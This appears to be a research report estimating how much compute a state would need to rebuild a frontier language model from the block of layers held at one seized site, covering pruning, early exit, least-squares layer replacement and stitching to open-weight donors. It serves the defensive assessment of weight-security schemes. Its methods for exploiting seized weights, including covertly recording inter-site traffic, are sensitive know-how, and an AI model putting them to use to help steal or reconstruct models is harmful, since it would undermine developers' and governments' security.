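# Rebuilding the missing layers of a partly seized AI model

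## What a seized site holds and what it lacks

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training until the model predicts text well. Training the largest models takes months on tens of thousands of specialised processors. One site cannot always supply enough electricity, so developers have begun to run a single training job across several data centres. If those data centres were in different countries, as they might be in a joint project between governments, any host country could seize the machines on its territory.

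What the host would gain depends on how the developers split the work among sites. Usually every site has the whole model, so the host would get all of it. The developers could instead give each site only some of the model's layers, the processing steps through which text passes in order. The host would then have a fragment that cannot run by itself. But a good deal of expensive training went into that fragment, and the host may be able to build the missing layers around it for less than a new model would cost. The smaller this saving, the more protection the split provides.

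### How text passes through the layers

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in the embedding, a table with one row per token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector, typically several thousand numbers long. The first layer processes these vectors, and each later layer processes the output of the one before it.

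A layer has two parts. Attention lets each position in the text draw information from earlier positions: it computes how relevant each earlier token is and mixes in their contents accordingly. The feed-forward network then processes each position on its own, and it contains most of the layer's weights. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes

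x ← x + attention(x), then x ← x + feed-forward(x).

Researchers call the running vector the residual stream because every layer reads it and adds to it. After the last layer, the output head, a second large table, converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. In the text "The capital of France is", for example, the vector at the final position initially encodes little more than the word "is". Attention adds information from "capital" and "France", and by the last layer the vector produces a high score for "Paris".

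In training, the developers compare the predicted probabilities with the token that really came next, and send a correction, the gradient, backwards from the output head through every layer to the embedding. Each layer therefore adapts to the vectors that earlier layers produce and to the way later layers use its output. The way these vectors encode information is largely arbitrary. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) show that one can multiply the vectors leaving one block by any invertible matrix, undo the multiplication at the entrance to the next, and fold both operations into the weights without changing the model's output, though normalisation steps need some extra care. Two models can therefore make identical predictions and still have incompatible layers, which makes it harder for anyone who holds one block to supply its neighbours.

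Large models outgrow single processors. The weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training needs several times that, while a common type of AI processor has 80 gigabytes of memory. One remedy is pipeline parallelism. The developers cut the stack of layers into consecutive runs, the pipeline stages, and give each stage its own group of machines. Long and colleagues write the whole model as a composition of its S stages:

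F(X₀) = f_S(… f₂(f₁(X₀)) …), with X_i = f_i(X_{i−1}; θ_i).

Here X₀ is the input text, θ_i is the weights of stage i, and X_i is the residual stream as it leaves that stage. Stage i sends only X_i to the next stage and gets back only the gradient of X_i. To keep every stage busy, the developers feed the text through in small portions, so the second stage works on one portion while the first starts on the next.

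Developers of large open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, have published their layer counts and pipeline sizes. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, in 16 pipeline stages, according to its 2024 technical report. The model would have had 128 layers, but Meta removed one each from the first and last stages to balance the load, because those stages also carry the embedding and the output head. DeepSeek-V3 (2024), with 671 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025), with about a trillion, each have 61 layers, and their developers report 16-way pipelines. Both are mixture-of-experts models, so most of their layers contain many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. If any of the three pipelines were spread evenly over four sites, each site would hold four stages, which is about 32 layers of Llama or 15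 of either other model.

### Whole copies or separate layers

Pipeline stages normally sit close together. Between distant sites, developers prefer data parallelism, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the training text. The sites then pool their gradients and apply the same update to every copy. Anyone who seized one of these sites would have the complete model, with no missing layers to rebuild. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run across 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, with data parallelism between the sites and pipeline division only inside each one.

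The multi-site runs that developers described in 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this pattern. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models with synchronous data parallelism over processor pods in multiple data centres. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, pooling gradients between them, and kept over 96% of the single-site speed. A newer family of methods, DiLoCo, lets the copies train separately for many steps before reconciling them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes Google's latest version, in which each cluster has its own copy and keeps training when others fail. Google DeepMind (2026) used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś,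 Sharma and Egan, 2025) also lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a multi-site run, though the distances between its sites are not public.

*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta has trained on more than 100,000 processors in several buildings since Llama 4, with data parallelism between buildings and pipeline stages within them. But Meta uses a "fully sharded" form of data parallelism, which splits the weights of every layer across all the participating machines and gathers each layer just before use. Each building therefore stores a slice of every layer and holds complete layers only briefly, so a seized building would lack part of every layer rather than a run of whole layers. A hybrid form, which the paper considers for longer distances, keeps a full set of weights in each group of machines, so each building would again have a complete copy.

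Dividing a model's layers between sites might become more common for engineering reasons. Data-parallel traffic grows with the number of weights, because the sites exchange a gradient for each one. Pipeline traffic grows with the amount of text in each step and the width of the residual stream, and adding experts to a layer changes neither. Li and colleagues find that data parallelism between buildings suits dense models, in which every token uses all the weights, and that pipeline division becomes the better choice as the number of experts rises. Many of the largest open-weight models are now mixture-of-experts models.

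Limited memory can also lead a developer to split a model across sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer who hides a training run in clusters of at most 16 top-end processors each. At the estimated training compute of GPT-5, the cheapest configuration was 2,880 clusters working in pairs, with each pair dividing one 180-billion-parameter model between them. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues still considered low-communication pipeline training an open question. In 2026, Long and colleagues called pipeline training over ordinary internet links well established. However, they work at Pluralis Research, a company whose business depends on it, and the public demonstrations are far below frontier size.

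Proposals for joint projects between countries have not considered dividing a model between sites in any detail. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle-sized economies pool their computing across borders. It mentions distributed training as the means but does not choose a way to divide the model. In the AI Alliance's trial run, announced in September 2026, four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models by exchanging weights, so each site had a working model throughout. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* describes this as a benefit because every partner may build its own derivative.

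Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes closer in purpose, since it aims to stop the strongest partner from taking the project over. It recommends encrypting the weights and giving a part to each founding country, with decryption possible only if two-thirds of them agree. A country with too few parts would have only unreadable data, but a site that trains layers must compute with them, and its machines ordinarily hold those weights in readable form.

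Pluralis has the one developed scheme for withholding a complete model from every participant, though its participants are strangers on the internet rather than states. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, wanted contributors to earn money from a jointly trained model, which they cannot do if anyone can take a copy. The scheme starts from pipeline division. Governments would use it for mutual security instead, but the technical question is the same.

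### First, middle and last sites

If a model's 100 layers are split in order across four sites, with 25 at each, a state that seizes the first site has the embedding and layers 1 to 25. It can feed in any text and compute the residual stream at layer 25 exactly as the original model would. It lacks everything after that, including the output head, so it cannot turn those vectors into predictions.

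At the last site, the state has layers 76 to 100 and the output head. These would produce the original model's predictions if they received the right vectors, but the state has nothing that can compute those vectors from text.

A middle site lacks both the first and last layers of the model. Layers 26 to 50 take in vectors in one internal code and output vectors in a later version of it, so they neither read nor produce text. The state must build a front part that supplies suitable input and a back part that uses the output, and it cannot test either against a correct prediction until it has some version of both.

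In each of these cases, the state holds one contiguous block, so the missing layers come before it, after it, or both. A gap with original layers on both sides arises only when someone holds two blocks that do not touch, such as those from the first and third sites. This matters for reading the research, because experimenters who remove layers from a model often take them from the inside. The remaining model still has its embedding, its output head, and trained layers next to each, whereas a seized block has at most one of the two ends.

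Some pipeline schedules would not fit this pattern. To reduce idle time, engineers often give each group of machines two or more separate runs of layers. In one example from Li and colleagues, four groups share eight runs, and the data passes through all four groups and then returns to the first for a second pass. If the groups were national sites, the first would hold the opening eighth of the model and another eighth from just past the middle, and seizing it would leave an inner gap. A second schedule runs down the line of groups and back up, so the first group holds both the opening and closing layers. A project that divided its model for protection would presumably avoid both schedules, and the three cases assume one unbroken run per site.

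### What the state is assumed to have

The state can read the weights it has seized, assuming that the operators had no time to erase them and that no encryption built into the processors keeps them locked. It can work out the width of the residual stream and the design of a layer from the shapes of the weight tables. It also has several trillion tokens of ordinary web text, books and code to train on, similar, if not identical, to the data the project used.

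The estimates assume that the state has no recordings of the traffic between sites. This is a strong assumption, because the state could use vectors captured at the boundary of the held block to learn what the missing layers send or receive, and train substitutes to imitate them directly. Recording a whole run would be impractical, because for a 100-layer model of the size considered below, the vectors crossing one boundary would fill more than 500,000 terabytes. But a billion tokens' worth would fit in about 36 terabytes, a small rack of disks. A host state that planned its seizure in advance could collect that much unnoticed, unless the project encrypted or monitored what its machines wrote to storage. The estimates therefore overstate the protection against a state that has prepared in this way.

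The state also has no access to the complete model through a leaked copy or a public service. If it did, it could train on the original model's answers, and the block it holds would be only part of its advantage. This assumption may also fail in practice, since a partner in a joint project would probably have been using the product.

### A reference model and a measure of protection

To compare the resources that rebuilding takes, this report uses a dense reference model with 100 layers and 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its layers are split across four sites, with 25 at each. Each layer has 4 billion parameters and each site 100 billion, ignoring the small share of weights in the embedding and output head. With the usual proportions inside a layer, the residual stream would be about 18,000 numbers wide.

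The standard rule for training compute, which Rahman also uses, is

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. On the forward pass each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, hence two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because each layer must work out two things: how its own weights should change, and what gradient to hand to the layer before it. Two and four make six. The rule leaves out some of the work of attention, which is minor at ordinary text lengths. For the reference model it gives

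6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is about 25 million hours on one NVIDIA H100 processor running at 40% of its peak speed, or a little over two months on 16,000 of them. Each site's 25 layers account for a quarter of the operations, or 9 × 10²⁴.

The reference model was chosen because it closely resembles Llama 3.1 405B, whose details Meta has published. Rahman gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B, which is no longer at the frontier. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, released in 2025, imply about 5 × 10²⁶, more than ten times as many. The absolute amount of computation would be correspondingly higher for a current model, so a relative measure is more useful.

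That measure is the rebuild ratio, which is the compute needed to reach the original model's performance from the held block, divided by the compute needed to train the whole model from scratch. At a ratio near 0, the state needs very little compute to rebuild the model, so dividing it gives almost no protection. At 1, the seized weights save the state no compute. Ratios above 1 have no practical meaning, since the state would discard the block and train from scratch. For the reference model, a ratio of 0.1 means 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than Rahman lists for the entire training of DeepSeek-V3.

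Pluralis Research had a similar idea first. Long's 2024 paper set the requirement that nobody could extract a usable model for less compute than training it from scratch. Two years later, Long and colleagues defined the excludability ratio, which is the compute an attacker needs to produce a model of equal performance, divided by the compute used to train the original. The 2024 requirement amounts to a ratio of at least 1. Their numerator includes the compute the attacker uses while taking part in the training, whereas the rebuild ratio leaves out the seizure, which depends more on police and diplomacy than on computing. Their attacker also collects every stage over time but has to cope with weights that the system keeps changing at the stage boundaries, while the state here starts with one stable block and none of the others.

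A rough first estimate for the reference model is 0.75, since the state has a quarter of the layers and must train the other three quarters, but the true figure could be higher or lower. Text must still pass through the held layers while the state trains the new ones, so having a quarter of the parameters saves less than a quarter of the work on each token. But the new layers may need far fewer than 15 trillion tokens if the held block already does something useful, or if the state can find replacements that someone else has trained. The state might also need fewer layers than the original had.

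## Running the model without the missing layers

The easiest thing a state could try is to run the layers it holds without the rest, perhaps after a little further training. Some researchers remove layers on purpose to make models smaller and faster, a practice called layer pruning, and have found that many models still answer questions well without a quarter of their layers, and a few without nearly half. But these pruned models keep a far larger share of their layers than one site holds.

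Pruning can work because the residual stream is a sum. If f_i stands for everything that layer i adds, the vector after the last of L layers is

x_L = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2(x_1) + … + f_L(x_{L−1}),

where x_0 comes from the embedding. Removing a layer takes one term out of this sum. It also changes the input to every later layer, so a loss near the start does more damage than one near the end. The safest layer to remove should be one that adds little to the running total.

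### Measuring how much a layer matters

The direct way to measure a layer's contribution is to remove it and see how much worse the model predicts text. The usual measure is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over a sample of text. Papers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. At a perplexity of 8, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed the last layer of Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, and its perplexity on a sample of books rose from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only that layer's attention raised perplexity to 7.65, and removing only its feed-forward network raised it to 12.35. They suspect that the last feed-forward network works as part of the output head.

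Comparing a layer's input with its output is quicker, because one pass through the intact model scores every layer at once. Men and colleagues define the Block Influence of layer i as

BI_i = 1 − average of [ (x_{i−1} · x_i) / (‖x_{i−1}‖ ‖x_i‖) ].

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vector entering the layer and the vector leaving it, and the average is over all tokens in a text sample. A score near 0 means that the layer barely turns the vector. To score a whole run of n layers, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, use the angular distance

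d = (1/π) × arccos[ (x_i · x_{i+n}) / (‖x_i‖ ‖x_{i+n}‖) ],

which is 0 if the vector leaves the run in the direction in which it entered, 0.5 if it has turned through a right angle, and 1 if it has reversed.

Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, and that one layer turns (4, 3) into (4, 4) and the next turns that into (3, 4). For each layer, the cosine between input and output is 28 / (5 × 5.66) = 0.99, so the Block Influence is 0.01. Across both layers the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, and the angular distance is arccos(0.96)/π = 0.09. If a third layer turned (3, 4) into (−4, 3), its cosine would be 0 and its Block Influence 1. A pruner would remove the first two layers and keep the third. Neither measure depends on length, so a layer that doubled (3, 4) to (6, 8) would score 0 and look useless.

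These methods roughly agree on which layers matter most. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Optimization and Architecture for Tiny Language Models*, skipped one, two or three adjacent layers at a time in four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Skipping the first two or three layers did severe damage, skipping layers near the end also did harm, and skipping layers in the middle did the least. Men and colleagues place the dispensable layers somewhat later, from the middle of the model to just before the last layer. One possible reason is that layers in the second half of a model do not build further on intermediate results from earlier layers, as experiments in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) show.

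There is less evidence for mixture-of-experts models. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) reports the effects of switching off some of the experts in each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 40-layer model. The first 30 layers were fragile and the last ten much more tolerant. This is less damaging than losing a whole layer, which would also remove the layer's attention and its other experts.

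### How much of a model pruning can remove

Gromov and colleagues ran the best-known test of how far pruning can go. They chose how many layers to remove, found the run of that length with the smallest angular distance, cut it out and connected the layers on either side. They then healed the model with QLoRA, a form of training that needs few computing resources. QLoRA compresses the existing weights to four bits each, leaves them fixed and trains small added matrices. Healing took 5,000 steps on ordinary web text and ran on a single processor.

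The main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. As the researchers removed more layers, accuracy stayed almost level and then dropped abruptly to about 25%.

| Model | Layers | Healing tokens | Share of layers removed at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 164 million | 45–55% |
| Llama 2 13B and 70B | 40 and 80 | 328 million | 45–55% |
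| Mistral 7B | 32 | 164 million | about 35% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 32 | 164 million | about 25% |
| Qwen 7B | 32 | 164 million | about 20% |
| Qwen 14B | 40 | 328 million | about 20% |

Healing delayed the collapse in accuracy only slightly, but it had a much larger effect on the loss. Without healing, the loss jumped towards the level of random guessing at about the point where accuracy collapsed. With healing, the loss rose slowly and steadily, even when 80% of the layers were gone. A heavily pruned model can therefore still produce plausible text after it has lost the ability to answer the questions. Some abilities decline sooner. For example, scores on school mathematics problems fell as soon as any layers were missing.

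Healing of this kind would take a state very little compute. Training 25 layers of the reference model on 328 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or about 2 × 10²⁰ in total, which is 1/180,000 of the compute used in the original training. If healing were enough to restore the model, the rebuild ratio would be close to zero.

Multiple-choice scores can make a pruned model look more capable than it is. Men and colleagues removed 27% of the parameters of Llama 2 7B, with no healing, and the model kept 86% of its average score over 13 benchmarks. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 45.4% to 44.0%. But its score for writing summaries fell from 19.4 to 0.7, so it could no longer write a usable paragraph. The 13-billion-parameter version's summary score fell less, from 23.5 to 17.6.

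Later methods lose even less, but they rely on things that a state would not have. In *E³-Pruner*, Yuan, Bai and colleagues (2025) removed a quarter of the layers of Qwen3-32B. After repair with 500 million tokens of training, its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had fallen only from 96.8% to 96%. They let the training process search for the best layers to drop, and they trained the shortened model to imitate the probabilities that the complete model gave to each token. A state with one site has no complete model to imitate and cannot choose which layers are missing.

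### Replacing a run of layers with one matrix

Instead of simply closing the gap, a pruner can put something very simple in it. Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, use a single matrix. Suppose that layers i+1 to i+n are to go. The researchers run a small sample of text through the intact model and record three things for every token: M, the output of the feed-forward network in layer i; Y, the residual stream just before layer i adds M to it; and H, the residual stream after layer i+n. They then look for the matrix T that makes Y + MT as close as possible to H. Least squares gives the answer directly:

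T = (MᵀM)⁻¹ Mᵀ (H − Y).

Because M is the output of a weight table, ReplaceMe can multiply T into that table, so the shortened model needs no extra parameters. With a quarter of its layers removed and no further training, Llama 2 7B kept 89.9% of its average benchmark score, or 92.5% when T was fitted to match the direction of H instead of its exact values. These results equal or beat those of several older methods that include healing. *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) fits a separate correction at each removed layer and reports higher average accuracy than the least-squares version of ReplaceMe in every combination of model and pruning method tested.

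A matrix cannot replace an arbitrary number of layers. It treats each token's vector separately, so it cannot bring in information from earlier positions as attention does. For the reference model, T would also contain only 18,000 × 18,000 (about 324 million) numbers, less than a tenth of the number of weights in one layer. Shopkhoev and colleagues find that when a large share of the layers is removed, the model needs healing as well as the matrix.

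None of these methods shows how much better a perfect choice of layers would do. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) answered this for small removals. They grouped the layers of four models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, into pairs. They removed every possible set of up to six pairs, or up to four in the largest model, and measured perplexity with and without a matrix in each gap. Llama 3.1 8B has 16 pairs, which gives nearly 15,000 shortened versions. Including a finer search on the smallest model, the total was about 53,000.

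With 12 of its 32 layers gone, the best unrepaired version of Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 84.2, against 13.7 for the intact model. The best repaired version had a perplexity of 35.1, so losing more than a third of the layers seriously damaged the model even with the ideal choice of layers and an ideal matrix. Su and colleagues also took a similar version, found by a faster search, and trained it lightly for 200 steps, which lowered its perplexity from 34.4 to 27.4.

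The search also showed that removing two nearby layers usually does more damage than the sum of removing each alone, so without repair it is best to spread the losses out. When eight or more layers were removed, taking out the best single block gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher than taking out the best set. A repair matrix compensates for much of this interaction, and with repair a single block is close to the best choice. When a model is divided between sites, the missing layers always form long unbroken runs, which is nearly the worst pattern without repair.

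In every model, removing any one of a few pairs more than doubled perplexity. These were usually the earliest pairs, and they always included the first. No matrix can repair a run of missing layers that begins at layer 1, because there is no earlier layer whose output it could transform.

Which layers are missing can matter more than how many. When Su and colleagues removed 8 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, choosing them to preserve its predictions of Wikipedia text, its MMLU accuracy fell from 68.4% to 27.0%, barely above guessing. When they instead removed eight layers from deep in the model, its accuracy was 67.1%. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and larger model, kept 92% of its accuracy on five multiple-choice tasks without 16 of its 64 layers, and 82% without 24, when a search chose which layers to remove based on those tasks.

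### Reading predictions from an inner layer

Early exit is closer to the situation of a state that has seized the first site. The model runs only up to some inner layer, and the output head then turns the residual stream from that layer into a prediction. Engineers use this to save time on easy tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase. Exiting at layer 25 of 100 uses exactly the layers that the first site holds, plus an output head, which the site usually lacks. Some smaller models use the same table for the embedding and the output head, and if a divided model did this, the first site would have both.

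In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tested exits at half depth in ordinary models and again after further training designed to make early exits work. Each table cell gives the result at full depth, then at half depth in the ordinary model, then at half depth after the further training. TriviaQA asks for short factual answers in the model's own words.

| Model and exit layer | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU accuracy (%) | TriviaQA accuracy (%) |
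|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, layer 16 of 32 | 4.3 → 1,900 → 8.1 | 46.0 → 38.9 → 40.2 | 58.5 → 0.6 → 11.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, layer 20 of 40 | 4.0 → 507 → 10.5 | 55.2 → 49.2 → 52.9 | 66.2 → 4.4 → 11.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 of 32 | 5.6 → 110,000 → 12.2 | 66.5 → 27.6 → 38.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 14.8 |

Without further training, the first half of a model is nearly useless for writing. A perplexity of 110,000 is about what Llama 3 would get by choosing at random from its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Stopping at a slightly later layer helps little. When stopped at layer 20 of 32, Llama 2 7B answered a request for code by repeating the word "bridge". In one coding example, Elhoushi and colleagues found that the output head first gave each token of the model's final answer at layer 23 of 32, on average.

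Further training repairs fluency much better than knowledge. After the Llama 2 models were trained on another 52 billion tokens and Llama 3 8B on another 419 billion, their perplexity at half depth fell to two or three times the full-depth value, but they still answered fewer than 15% of the TriviaQA questions. Training 25 layers of the reference model on 52 billion tokens would take about 3 × 10²² operations, a rebuild ratio of roughly 0.001. The state might get somewhat better results for the same effort, since Elhoushi and colleagues had to keep the full model working while they improved its exits, but it would have only a quarter of the model's depth to work with instead of half.

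Their method includes skipping layers at random during training, so that the model learns not to depend on any one of them. This builds on LayerDrop, a 2019 technique from Fan and colleagues that made models more robust to losing layers later. If a joint project trained its model this way to save computing, each site's block of layers would probably be more useful on its own.

Newer models seem to be less suited to early exit. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) gave six ordinary models an unrealistic advantage by computing the final layer's token scores in advance and letting each model stop at a layer whenever its scores there were already close enough to the final ones. They then measured how much of each model could be skipped with at most a 5% loss of accuracy. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers, Llama 3 8B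 0.2%, and Llama 4 Scout 0.3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b could skip the most of the six, at 7.3%. They also find that larger models can skip more and mixture-of-experts models less, and that the longer a model trains, the more its decisions move into the final layers. A current frontier model is large, but it is usually also a heavily trained mixture of experts, so these trends conflict.

A trained exit should do better than the original output head, which was trained only on the last layer's output. The tuned lens, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), adds a small map at each layer for this purpose. But it is usually fitted to match the final layer's predictions, as *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes, and computing those requires the whole model.

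A state could copy the method in *EE-Tuning* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) almost unchanged. It freezes the model, attaches new exits to inner layers and trains the exits to predict the next token of ordinary text. An exit may be just a new output head, or it may include a feed-forward network or one complete layer. The method never loads the layers beyond the last exit. *EE-Tuning* used 1.3 billion tokens on Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. Its exits start as copies of the original output head and nearby layers, but training also works from random values, more slowly.

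Training a new output head and one new layer at the first site of the reference model would take about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, less than one part in 100,000 of the original training compute. Most of this, 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, is for passing 1.3 billion tokens forward through the 25 frozen layers, which takes two operations per weight for each token because no gradient has to go back through them. Pan and colleagues report speed-ups of 1.2 to 1.6 times from early exits with little loss of quality, but their results don't measure how good such a model would be, because tokens that are difficult to predict at their exits still go through the rest of the original layers.

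### What one seized site could do alone

People who prune a model choose the layers whose removal hurts performance least, and they usually stop after removing a quarter or a third of the layers. A state that seizes one of four sites cannot choose which layers to lose, and it lacks three quarters of the model, including the first layers, the last layers or both. All the models that Gromov and colleagues tested fell to chance on MMLU well before 75% of their layers had been removed.

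Pruning experiments measure how well a model does without certain layers when it still has all the others, whereas a state needs to know how well those layers do when the others are missing. If two layers do much the same work, removing either one barely affects the model, so both look unnecessary, but removing both may ruin it. Su and colleagues found that with 12 of 28 layers removed from their smallest model, the actual rise in loss differed from the sum of the rises from removing each layer alone by half its size on average. Adding up the scores of single layers therefore can't predict what happens without 75 of them.

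**The first site.** Most of the evidence bears on this case. Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which removes the deepest layers but keeps the very last one. Applied to 75% of the 80 layers in Llama 2 70B, it leaves the first 19 layers and the last, which is nearly a first site's block with the original output stage attached. Before healing, this rule did much worse than their main method. After healing, the two did about equally well. Loss rose modestly, but MMLU accuracy was at chance once the removal passed the collapse point. The state would also have to train the output stage, which takes little compute, as the figures for early exit show. It would probably end up with a model that writes fairly fluent text but knows little. Llama 3 8B, which anyone may download, scores 66.5% on MMLU, so the rebuilt model would give the state nothing it could not already get.

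At the last site, the state has the output head but lacks the first layers, whose removal does the most damage in every pruning study. It could train a new embedding that feeds tokens straight into layer 76. But this embedding would give a token the same vector wherever it appears, while the original vectors at that depth held information that 75 layers had gathered from the surrounding text. Attention in the held layers could recover some of that information, though those layers were trained on vectors that already contained it. Fitting the embedding would also take about twice as much compute per token as fitting an exit to the first site, because the gradient has to travel back through all 25 held layers. None of these studies runs the last part of a model alone in this way, so how well it would work is a guess, but it would probably do worse than the first site's block.

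The middle site's layers, 26 to 50, would face both of the problems above if they were given a new embedding in front and a new output head behind. Middle layers are often the easiest to remove, but this shows only that the rest of the model can work without them, not that they can work without the rest. Again, none of the pruning or early-exit studies tests this arrangement.

A linear substitute does not help in any of these cases. It carries vectors from one trained layer to another across a gap, so it needs original layers on both sides, which a single unbroken block cannot supply. Methods that fill a lost pipeline stage from its neighbours fail for the same reason. The exception would be an unusual pipeline schedule, such as the one that gives the first group both the opening and the closing layers. Even then, the least-squares formula needs H, the vectors that the missing layers would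 have produced. Without recorded traffic to supply them, the state would have to train the matrix on ordinary text, passing each prediction error back through the closing layers. A gap covering three quarters of the model would also far exceed the largest gap that Su and colleagues created and repaired, which was 12 of 28 layers, or about 43%.

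## Borrowing replacement layers from an open-weight model

A state that cannot run its block alone could replace the missing layers with layers from an open-weight model, called the donor. For example, if it held the first 25 layers of the reference model, it could send their output into the last three quarters of the donor. But the donor's layers were trained on vectors from the donor's own earlier layers, and the held layers encode information differently. Stitching addresses this by training a small map between the two sets of layers while keeping all the original weights frozen.

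Stitching takes very little compute, but the state already has a complete donor model that works without the seized layers, so a joined model is worth having only if it performs better than the donor. Published experiments with language models give little reason to expect that when only the map between the two models is trained.

### How stitching works

Suppose that a researcher has two complete models, A and B, and wants to run the first i layers of A followed by the layers of B after layer j. The usual procedure has four steps:

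1. Run the same text through both models.
2. For every token, record a, the residual stream after layer i of A, and b, the residual stream after layer j of B.
3. Use least squares to find the matrix P and the vector c that bring aP + c as close as possible to b.
4. Run new text through the first i layers of A, the map and the remaining layers of B, and measure the loss.

If vectors had only two numbers, A might use the first to mark plural words and the second to mark names, while B did the reverse. P would then only have to swap the two numbers. Real models spread each piece of information over thousands of numbers, but a matrix can often still convert one code into the other. Where it can't, researchers use a small neural network instead.

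The idea comes from image recognition. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015 to test whether two networks had learned equivalent internal representations, according to *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026). They used a linear map to join the lower layers of one image classifier to the upper layers of another, including pairs with different designs or different training images. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak joined networks of the same design that differed in random starting weights, width, amount of training or training objective. In such experiments, the joined network typically lost between 0 and 10% of the accuracy of the network that supplied its upper layers, according to *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

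*KLAS* (Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) calls the fit in step 3 direct matching. In the alternative, task loss matching, the researcher runs the whole joined model, compares its answers with the correct ones and adjusts the map to reduce the error. For a language model, the error is the ordinary next-token loss. This method needs no recording of b, but the gradient has to pass back through all the remaining layers of B to reach the map.

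Neither method would strain a state's budget. Even with a donor as wide as the reference model, a few million tokens are enough to fit P, because each token supplies an equation for every column of P. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) used about 1.55 million pairs of vectors for models a quarter as wide. Passing ten million tokens through 25 layers of each model would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one nine-millionth of the original training compute. Task loss matching on a billion tokens would take between 1 × 10²¹ and 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, depending on how many layers lie behind the map. Even the higher figure is less than 1/25,000 of the original training compute.

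### What the state can record at each site

Direct matching requires vectors from both sides of the join. The state can always record the donor's vectors, because it has the whole donor, but it can record the held model's vectors only at the first site.

The state can fit a map from the output of layer 25 to the donor's residual stream at a suitable depth. It has no vectors from the original model's later layers, so it cannot train the donor's layers to continue as the original would have. Direct matching is also limited because a perfect fit would give the donor's later layers the same vectors they normally receive, and the joined model would behave exactly like the donor. Mai and colleagues suggest that some mismatch may help, because it lets the map pass on information that the second model's own early layers don't compute. To benefit from the held block, the state would have to find such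 a mismatch by training on the prediction loss.

At the last site, the donor would supply the early layers, and layers 76 to 100 would finish the computation. Without a record of the vectors that used to enter layer 76, the state must train the map from the donor's vectors to layer 76 by backpropagating the prediction loss through 25 frozen layers.

A middle site needs two maps, one from the donor into layer 26 and one from layer 50 back to the donor. The state would have to train both together on the prediction loss. The joined model could then seem to work even if the held layers contributed nothing. Those layers only add to the residual stream, and the reference model's stream is wider than many donors', so the two maps could carry the donor's vectors through in directions that the held layers barely change. The state could check for this by removing the held layers and connecting the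 two maps directly.

Training a map through many frozen layers can also give poor results. Mai and colleagues joined two 24-layer image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, and tested them on classifying satellite photographs. When they joined the models after layer 2 and trained the map only on the task, accuracy was 25.1%, while simple classifiers on top of the two individual models reached 46.7% and 53.5%. They attribute the low accuracy to the many frozen layers between the map and the output where the error is measured. Accuracy rose to 51.7% when they first trained the map to reproduce the final output of the complete second model. The state could do the same at the first site, where the second model is the donor, but not at the last site, where the second model is the one with missing layers.

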